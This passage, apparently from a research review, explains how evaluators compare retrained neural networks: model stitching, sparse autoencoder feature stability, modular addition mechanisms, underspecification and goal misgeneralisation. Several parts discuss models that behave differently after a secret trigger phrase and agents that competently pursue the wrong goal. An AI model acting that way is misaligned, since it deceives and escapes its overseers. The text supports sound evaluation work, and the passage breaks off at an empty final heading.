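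The experimenters train the map on the synthetic images, using the response of the receiver, B, to each image as the target, and then test the joined network on real images. If B relies on shape, it will respond differently to the red mess than to a 7, so the map learns the wrong correspondence and the joined network fails on real digits. The map still works if B is insensitive to the same features as the sender, because B then responds to both images alike. The target has to come from B because training on labels would change almost nothing, since both images have the same label and produce nearly the same activations in the sender.

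With this change, the similarity score of the sender that relied on the added pixel fell to chance. The method also greatly reduced the map's use of cues that neither network had seen in training, often to almost nothing. The score fell faster with depth for a sender trained from a different seed than for the receiver's own early layers. Ordinary retraining therefore also changes what a network ignores, so this measure needs a seed baseline too. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) were more alike on this measure than ordinary networks.

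The paper has no independent standard of similarity to check the scores against, and it tests only image classifiers. Images built from random pixels may also be unlike anything the receiver has processed, so two networks could disagree about them and still use the same cues in real photographs. The test detects things that the sender ignores and the receiver uses, so it may well miss a sensitivity that only the sender has, such as a reaction to a rare trigger phrase.

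### Equivalence for one task and not for another

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer a theory of what stitching measures. Usable information is the amount by which a representation Z reduces uncertainty about an answer Y for predictors of a limited kind, such as linear ones:

usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that these predictors can achieve without Z, and H(Y | Z) is the lowest they can achieve with it. Two representations are equivalent for a task if a predictor that has either one gains no usable information about the answer from the other.

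Suppose house cats, lynxes, dogs and wolves are equally common in a dataset. One network's representation identifies the species, and the other's reveals only whether the animal belongs to the cat or dog family.

| Task | Information needed | First network supplies | Second network supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the family | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Name the species | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

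The two representations are equivalent for naming the family but not for naming the species. Almudévar and Ortega prove that equivalence on a detailed task guarantees equivalence on any coarser task whose answer follows from the detailed one. The reverse doesn't hold. Reconstructing the whole input is the most demanding task, and two representations equivalent for it are equivalent for every task whose answer depends only on the input.

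The theory also explains why stitching in one direction isn't enough. On the species task, the first network can supply everything the second network's later layers use, so that stitch passes. The reverse stitch fails because the second network no longer distinguishes a cat from a lynx. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions and keep the lower score.

They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and found that stitching often worked better in one direction than in the other. For networks trained to sort images into 100 classes, they also measured similarity on that task and on a coarser one that merged the classes into 20 groups. Similarity was at least as high on the coarser task, apart from rare exceptions they attribute to noise in training the maps. They tested no transformers or language models.

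On this account, we should expect the first result of Smith and colleagues. When every digit has its own background colour, colour and shape carry the same information about the answer, so the two networks are equivalent for that task on that data. They stop being equivalent once the colours vary independently of the digits. It was a mistake to infer from the first result that the networks use the same features, because colour and shape lead to the same answers on that dataset.

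Similarly, in a safety test, two language models may be equivalent for sorting requests into harmful and harmless but not for identifying the kind of harm involved. Evaluators should choose the most detailed practical task and include examples in which the cues a model might rely on point to different answers.

### What a pass and a fail are worth

A pass is good evidence that the sender's representations contain what the receiver needs for the tested task, in a form that a linear map can deliver. It is therefore evidence against the narrow claim that retraining has made a model's internals incompatible with the old ones. It is much weaker evidence about the model's aims. Suppose a retrained model misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand. Even if the joined network got all of those prompts wrong, its error would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the 3 points that Bansal and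 colleagues sometimes found between seeds.

An untrained sender is a useful control. If it passes at the same layer, the trained sender's pass is not evidence of what training taught it. Another control, suggested by the shifted-label experiment, is to check whether the map can attach the receiver's outputs to the wrong labels as easily as to the right ones. If it can, success with the right labels is weak evidence of a shared code. A colour network could pass both controls, so a test on data where the cues disagree is still needed.

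Researchers disagree about what a failure means. Balogh and Jelasity think task loss matching is suitable for showing a lack of similarity, because a method that succeeds so easily should succeed if any good map exists. Smith and colleagues think a failure may only mean that training did not find the map. Their results support this, since accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% when they restarted training for one difficult stitch from different initial maps.

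An evaluator can help determine whether a failed stitch reflects a real difference or poor training of the map by running the same training procedure on cases where a good map should exist. For a layer stitched to itself, the identity is a perfect map, so if training cannot find a good one there, a failure elsewhere is weak evidence of a real difference. If other runs of the model's training recipe are available, the evaluator can stitch those together as well. If training finds good maps in these controls but still fails on the suspect model after several restarts, the difference is probably real.

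The direction in which the replacement fails helps identify how the models differ. If the old model's early layers can replace the new model's, but not the reverse, the new model has probably lost information that the task needs. That looks more like lost capability than a new goal, and an ordinary test of the missing skill can check it.

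## Comparing features and circuits across runs

Model stitching tests a whole layer at once, so a failed stitch doesn't show which concept one network encodes and the other lacks. To find out, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as sums of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. An evaluator who trains one SAE on an old model and another on its replacement might find a feature labelled "flattery" only in the new model's dictionary. This difference may come from the SAEs' random seeds rather than a change in the model, since a second SAE trained on the old model with a different seed might have found the same feature.

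### How a sparse autoencoder produces named features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An SAE replaces them with a much longer list of features, for example 16,384 for a layer of 768 neurons, and works in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix and adds constants, which gives one number per feature.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these numbers to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest, with k often around 64.
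3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number z by that feature's direction d and adds up the results.

The reconstruction of the activation vector is therefore

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

where b is a constant vector and most of the z's are zero. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the squared difference between h and ĥ small.

The features have no names at this stage. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave a language model 40 text samples that activated a feature and had it write a short explanation of the feature. They then scored the explanation by how well the language model could use it to predict which other texts activate the feature.

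Training rewards only good reconstruction, and many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well. The starting weights affect which one training finds.

### The same model analysed twice

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on one frozen model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed that set the SAEs' starting weights. Because features have no natural order, the researchers matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the total similarity of the paired directions. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

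Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other dictionary, with which it had a cosine of only 0.10, was active on fragments of words, often in other languages. A feature with a clear label may therefore not turn up again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists instability across seeds among the known failure modes of SAEs.

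Sharing a seed can instead exaggerate the agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection. They suspect that an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 depended on the shared seed. An evaluator who uses the same seed for two models' SAEs may likewise overestimate how similar the models are.

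### Stable features and unstable ones

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. The threshold for a match was again a cosine of at least 0.7, this time using only the decoder directions. Features reappeared 75% of the time on average, but few were near that average. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and just under a tenth were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% (the paper gives slightly different shares in two places for what looks like the same setting).

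The researchers deleted a random set of stable features from the SAE's reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They then did the same with four times as many unstable features, since these are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Deleting the unstable features still had much less effect on both prediction and reconstruction quality.

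Unstable features also tended to track spelling instead of meaning. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones.

A feature that appears in one dictionary but not in another is probably minor, but it could still matter for safety. The test measured average effects on ordinary web text, and a feature that is active only on a rare trigger phrase would barely affect that average. Rare features also tend to be unstable.

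Good explanations don't reliably distinguish stable features from unstable ones. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The stable features mostly disappeared, but some of the remaining features still had high-scoring explanations.

### Two dictionaries for one space

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features, though individually irreproducible, lie in a part of the activation space that does recur. They took the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one dictionary and found that these accounted for the unstable features of other dictionaries almost as well as those dictionaries' own main directions did. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one dictionary contains the three coordinate axes

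(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another contains

u = (2, −1, 2)/3, v = (2, 2, −1)/3, w = (−1, 2, 2)/3

All six vectors have length 1, so the cosine between an axis and one of the new directions is the matching coordinate, which is either 0.67 or −0.33. No pair reaches 0.7, so by the usual test the dictionaries would share no features. But both dictionaries span all of three-dimensional space. For instance, the first axis equals (2u + 2v − w)/3.

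If the first axis carried a property such as flattery, the first dictionary would have a flattery feature and the second would not, though both would contain the information. An evaluator who searched the second dictionary by label might wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent flattery.

The two dictionaries are not always equally good. An SAE's feature activations cannot be negative, so the second dictionary can't express the first axis exactly, since that requires a negative amount of w. If the activations lie mostly along the axes, training should favour the first dictionary, which needs only one feature at a time. If they are spread evenly in all directions, neither dictionary is better, and the seed can determine which one the SAE learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested something close to this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features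 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features they learned for the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time, though the plane itself was reproducible. The researchers note that this shows how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

Spans can also match by chance. The plane through u and v contains 8/9 of the squared length of the first axis and 5/9 of each of the others, an average of 2/3. Any plane in three dimensions would give the same average. In general, an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains r/d of the squared length of a random direction on average. The unstable features in GPT-2 occupied an effective 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, so even an unrelated subspace of that size would contain about 60% of their squared length.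 A complete dictionary of 16,384 features will normally span the entire layer, so two complete dictionaries will normally have the same span whether or not their features match. Comparing spans is therefore informative only for small groups of features, with random directions as a baseline.

### The effect of dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between seeds. Allowing more active features per token also reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results for dictionary size. The table gives the share of unstable features.

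| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

These figures vary so much that an evaluator can't use the instability measured in one model as the expected level for another model, or even for another layer of the same model.

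Stability also depends on the number of active features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Older SAEs, which use a ReLU and a penalty on large activations instead of TopK, were far more stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, with under 1% of features unstable. But they reconstructed the activations less accurately, so an evaluator who chose them for their stability would miss more of what the layer contains.

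Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they prove that if activations are sums of a few "atomic" features that combine freely, no other dictionary can describe them as efficiently as the one made of those features. They also show that, under further conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features should recover the most common ones first. In two embedding models (which turn texts into vectors), about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 features.

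This is compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. Seventy per cent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of a dictionary of 131,072. Nearly every SAE could well find the same core of common features, along with many rarer ones that depend on the seed. If so, a missing core feature would be much better evidence of a change in the model than a missing rare one.

### Different neurons in the model itself

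Many neurons have no close match between separately trained models, as the earlier comparisons of image classifiers showed. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, found that making such networks wider hardly improved the match. To test whether any arrangement of neurons would work, they took a network with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation before a layer's activation function, froze that layer and everything before it, and retrained the rest. The retrained layers could not recover the original accuracy, and doing this to successive layers reduced accuracy about as much as leaving those layers untrained.

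Many sets of neurons can therefore work, though a randomly chosen set does not. When Brown and colleagues froze the first two blocks of an old network and trained a new one on top of them, the later neurons matched the old network's much better. This supports the earlier suggestion that copies of a model that share their early training will differ less than independent runs.

Two networks with different neurons might still carry out the same computation. Researchers have studied this most closely in networks small enough to reverse-engineer.

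### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. A network receives two numbers a and b and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes how, across studies of this task, trained networks regularly arrange the numbers in a circle. A network usually has several circles of different frequencies. On a circle of frequency f, the number a lies at an angle of 360° × f × a/n, so the order of the numbers around the circle depends on f.

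Researchers have described two ways of getting from the circle to the answer. The "Clock" algorithm adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The "Pizza" algorithm, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) introduced, averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, at

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

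Its direction gives half the sum of the angles, but it points the opposite way if the first factor is negative. The network handles this by taking an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. For n = 12 and a frequency of 1, here are four sums whose answer is 4.

| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: average point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 30° and 90° | 120° | 0.87 from the centre, towards 60° |
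| 0 + 4 | 0° and 120° | 120° | 0.50 from the centre, towards 60° |
| 6 + 10 | 180° and 300° | 120° | 0.50 from the centre, towards 240° |
| 5 + 11 | 150° and 330° | 120° | At the centre |

The Clock puts all four sums at the same point, while the Pizza puts them on one line through the centre. The Pizza can't get the answer to 5 + 11 from this circle because the two numbers are opposite each other, so it also needs circles of other frequencies.

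These differences do not come from the random seed alone. The Clock is associated with learned attention and the Pizza with attention fixed to be uniform, which is a change the experimenters made to the model's design. However, *The Clock and the Pizza* also found networks that used both algorithms at once.

### One algorithm or several?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks solve modular addition and related tasks in one general way, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Rotating by an angle, as the Clock does, is a special case. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), other researchers then analyzed networks trained under identical conditions to combine permutations, and found a different mechanism based on cosets. For numbers, a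 coset is a set such as {1, 4, 7, 10}, whose members leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

McCracken and colleagues argue that these accounts are compatible at a higher level. They draw on the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large modular problem into small ones. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that share that remainder, and the two cosets have only one number below 91 in common.

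They claim that trained networks do this approximately. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on one circle, and the network adds up the evidence from all the circles. With frequencies f₁, f₂ and so on, a simplified score for a candidate answer k is

cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + cos(2πf₂(k − a − b)/n) + …

Every term is 1 for the correct answer. For n = 59 and a single frequency of 1, the best wrong answer scores 99.4% as high as the right one. Adding a second frequency, 27, reduces this to 92%, because numbers that are neighbours on the first circle are mostly far apart on the second. McCracken and colleagues prove that if the frequencies are chosen at random, a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer clearly. They also found that trained networks use about that many across a wide range of n.

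In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that the 2023 researchers had released. Among the neurons of a single frequency in each network, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the activations formed the disc that the Pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. However, in one of their own designs, which receives the two numbers side by side instead of combined, the activations needed four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a ring.

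The dispute is partly about the facts and partly about what counts as the same mechanism.

| Level of description | Do the modular addition networks share a mechanism? |
|---|---|
| Frequencies and phases of the neurons | Only if training happens to pick the same ones |
| Way of combining the two numbers | No according to the 2023 paper, yes for Clock and Pizza networks according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
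| Shape of the first layer's activations | A disc in most designs, a torus in one |
| Approximate Chinese remainder theorem | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes, if every network adds correctly |

An evaluator therefore has to choose a level of description before comparing two models. If the description is too detailed, every retrained network counts as having a new mechanism. If it is too abstract, a network that answers honestly and one that answers honestly except after a secret phrase could both be described as "answers questions". The description has to be detailed enough to distinguish a model with the suspected problem from one without it.

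### Testing equivalence without an interpretation

Analyzing a network by hand is slow, and two research teams may describe the same mechanism in different words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require describing the mechanism. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

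The tester first finds the parts of each model that don't contribute to the task, then alters them to produce variants that should still work in the same way. The tester then checks whether model A's representations are closer to those of its own variants or to those of model B, and does the same for B. Closeness means how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other.

If the mechanisms differ, each model should always be closer to its own variant. If they are the same, its own variant should be closer only about half the time. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score called congruity:

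congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is how often a model's own variant was closer. With ten rounds, s = 20 gives a congruity of 0, s = 15 gives 0.5, and s = 10 gives 1.

They first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, built transformers that carried them out, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are.

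They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Although the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families, compared with 0.13 between them.

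Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds that relate how similar representations are to whether interpretations are equivalent. The upper bound becomes loose when an interpretation is so abstract that very different networks can implement it. Similar representations are then weak evidence about whether two interpretations are equivalent, so the comparison depends on the level of abstraction, as it does in the modular addition dispute.

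The test is promising, but it requires knowing which parts of a model are irrelevant. For the sentences about John and Mary, that information came from earlier studies. Like other tests of equivalence, the test also covers only the task and inputs used.

### Checking a feature that only one model seems to have

An evaluator who finds a feature in the new model's dictionary but not in the old one's should first repeat the analysis with new SAE seeds on both models. Suppose the models are identical and an SAE finds the feature 75% of the time. With one SAE per model, the chance of finding it in the new model and missing it in the old is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19%. With five SAEs per model, the chance of finding a feature in all five of the new model's dictionaries and none of the old model's is at most 1 in 1,024, however often SAEs find it. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, that could still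 produce up to 16 false alarms on average, so a feature that passes this test is only a candidate for a real difference between the models.

If training several SAEs would take too much compute, statistics from a single SAE can partly substitute. The neighbour-crowding paper used six such statistics to predict which features were stable, and ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when using only how often a feature was active.

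The rule for matching features also needs care. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) first excludes features whose encoder and decoder directions are barely aligned, since these have mostly collapsed during training. Comparing feature directions by cosine similarity makes sense for a model before and after fine-tuning. Neurons in separately trained models don't correspond, so it is better to compare the features' activation patterns on the same texts.

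The evaluator should then check how well a linear combination of a few of the old model's features, such as those active on the same texts, approximates the feature's direction. If these features approximate it much better than they approximate random directions, the old model may well encode the same property using different features. For separately trained models, the evaluator must first use a linear map to convert the direction into the old model's activation space.

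Whether the feature affects the model's outputs is a separate question that requires an intervention to answer. The evaluator can run the model with the SAE's full reconstruction in place of the real activations, run it again with the feature set to zero, and compare the outputs. Both runs use the reconstruction because it is imperfect and slightly changes the outputs by itself. Setting other features that are active about as often to zero shows how large an effect to expect by chance. The prompts should include some that activate the feature strongly.

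The evaluator should also remove the same direction from the old model's activations, even if no SAE found a feature there. If the outputs change in the same way, both models use the property and only the dictionaries differed. If they change only in the new model, the models themselves differ, and the evaluator can then check whether the affected behaviour is harmful.

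## Testing whether matched networks behave alike on unfamiliar inputs

Two networks can get the same test score by following different rules, as long as the rules give the same answers on the test. The networks then behave differently only on inputs where the rules give different answers. This is the strongest reason not to dismiss an internal difference between training runs, because the difference may reflect a rule that we can't distinguish from the intended one through routine testing.

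### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs all started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

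On the standard test, pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model using it would wrongly conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor".

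| Test examples | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| HANS, word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS. Some models therefore used the shortcut almost all the time, while others did not use it at least part of the time. The standard test did not reveal this difference.

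The last two rows show that accuracy on swapped sentences depended heavily on the seed, while every model failed on passives. An evaluator who compared one of these models with the other 99 would therefore consider its failure on passives normal. A seed baseline can help evaluators spot an unusual run, but not a fault that the training recipe produces in every run.

### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over another, so arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which one it produces. The models may behave very differently in use. They found evidence of this in image recognition,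 medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, where following the wrong rule improves performance on the training data. For example, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a classifier trained on the photographs relied on the ink. Any model that made the best possible use of those photographs would do the same, so retraining with a new seed shouldn't help. Underspecification, by contrast, produces models that fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

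Some of the measured variation between seeds, however, is noise from the limited size of the test set. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another sentence-pair task. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but he estimated that it would be only 0.21 with unlimited test examples. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Real differences between runs therefore accounted for about 7% of the variance in the smaller model's test error and 86% in the larger one's. Noise of this size could not produce a range from 0% to 66%, but it could easily make two equally good models look different on a small test.

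### Runs that split into groups

Later work suggests that runs often fall into distinct groups instead of spreading out evenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The examples fitted two rules. The first, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The second moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that has barked will sleep", the first rule gives "Will the dog that has barked sleep?" and the second gives "Has the dog that barked will sleep?"

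On test sentences where the rules disagree, a model scores 100% if it always follows the correct rule and 0% if it always follows the other. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Models with three layers mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently. Extra layers made the models more systematic but didn't determine which rule they followed. Filling the rest of the training data with sentences that favour the correct rule didn't eliminate the wrong rule.

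An average over seeds can therefore be misleading. If 55 of 80 models score 100% and the other 25 score 0%, the average is 69%, a score that none of the models got.

Zhao and colleagues found similar groups in a larger language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output weights with random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When a tenth of the data was multiple-choice, some of the 80 runs scored near 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the rest scored 25% (chance level) or more. A version three times as large did not split into groups on the same mixture. The runs near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, so this experiment shows random variation in a capability rather than in a choice between rules. Randomising only these weights may also produce less variation than training the whole model from scratch.

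*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models trained from scratch in the same five sizes as PolyPythias, also with ten seeds per size. It reports that some capabilities appear suddenly and at random during training, when a model learns the attention patterns they require. This may be one reason PolyPythias models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual answers.

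### Internal signs of the rule

If two networks follow different rules, examining their internals may reveal this before anyone tests them on unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or that the brackets were properly nested. The string "())(" has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, so the two rules classify it differently.

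All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagreed, most networks clearly followed one rule or the other. A smaller third group answered according to the first bracket alone, a shortcut they did not use on familiar strings. The researchers suspect that this shortcut was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. The networks also varied in depth and other settings, and those with one layer never learned nesting, so the seed was not the only cause of these differences.

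The researchers then examined the networks' attention on familiar strings. In some networks, an attention head singled out the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and these networks usually applied the nesting rule to unfamiliar strings. Yet when the researchers disabled these heads, they found that some types had been working against the rule. A feature can therefore help predict what a network will do without causing it.

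*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes earlier work that grouped the 100 BERT models by whether a path of low training error connected their weights. The groups were essentially the same as those produced by sorting the models by their success on the word-overlap examples. In this case, an internal difference that an evaluator might have dismissed as seed variation corresponded to a difference in rules.

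Both results require many models whose behaviour on the revealing inputs is already known. An evaluator with a single new model can use internal signs to decide what to test, but still has to run the tests.

### Similar representations on failed problems

High representational similarity doesn't show that models reason in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied 16 language models from eight families, 14 of them in the main comparison, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA (centered kernel alignment, a measure of representational similarity) between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, compared with 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Pairs of models that gave different answers also had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906).

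Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make the models spread their attention widely, which makes their representations more alike. In six models, attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved, but this is only a correlation. Usama and Chang conclude that the similarity reflects how the models process their inputs, not a shared way of reasoning.

The results show that models can have a high CKA and still disagree or fail, but not that they reason alike when they fail or differently when they succeed. The pattern was almost absent for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. CKA also fell from 0.875 in earlier layers to 0.274 in the layers after a probe could first predict whether the answer would be correct. But a low CKA is weak evidence of different reasoning, as the earlier results on linear networks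 showed.

The absolute scores are also hard to interpret. Across all 800 problems, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The paper uses the uncorrected CKA formula, which would give two 4,096-neuron layers of pure noise a score of about 0.95 on 200 inputs. The bias is probably smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions. A second measure, based on which problems were nearest neighbours, also gave higher similarity on the hard problems (0.645 compared with 0.584), so the ordering may well be real. The models came from different families, so the study doesn't measure how much models vary when only the random seed changes.

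### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Models trained from different seeds differ in accuracy if some misjudge sentences about doctors and lawyers more often than others. The seed variation that matters for alignment is in goal misgeneralisation, where a system remains competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong aim.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in an unfamiliar setting but pursues the wrong goal. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to train agents to play a video game that rewarded them only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to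 the end, often skipping the coin. If the agent had died or got stuck, that would have been a capability failure instead.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why it matters whether an agent fails because it predicts the effects of its actions badly or because it has the wrong goal. Better predictions should help with the first problem, but they could make an agent with the wrong goal more effective at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that a failure should be blamed on a wrong goal only if the system was capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

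In the coin experiment, the wrong goal was consistent across seeds. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a case where the goal depended on the seed. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered each agent a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most in both groups still moved through the maze efficiently. Their choices seem to have differed because a screen displays yellow as a mixture of red and green light, which the agents received as separate channels. Agents could find the yellow line during training through either channel, but one that had learned to use the green channel would then pursue the green line, while one that used the red channel would pursue the yellow gem.

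The researchers counted steps to measure competence separately from preference. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one moving at random. In another experiment, with 512 seeds and a white line as the goal, only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another agent performed worse than random movement when both objects were lines of a single primary colour. The first agent may show goal misgeneralisation, while the second mainly shows lost capability.

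It may seem a stretch to attribute goals to such simple agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were at least coherent. They offered each of 108 agents all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and gave each object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))

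Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required this consistency. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first, and reversing the order could change their final preferences considerably. Changing the training recipe can therefore alter an agent's aims even if the agent does well on its latest task. Narrow harmful training data can also alter an agent's aims, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

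All of these agents are tiny, and their goals are objects in a maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think similar outliers could exist among large models, but they consider it infeasible to repeat the experiment on frontier models. So we don't know how often a new seed alone changes the aims of such a model.

### Designing the test

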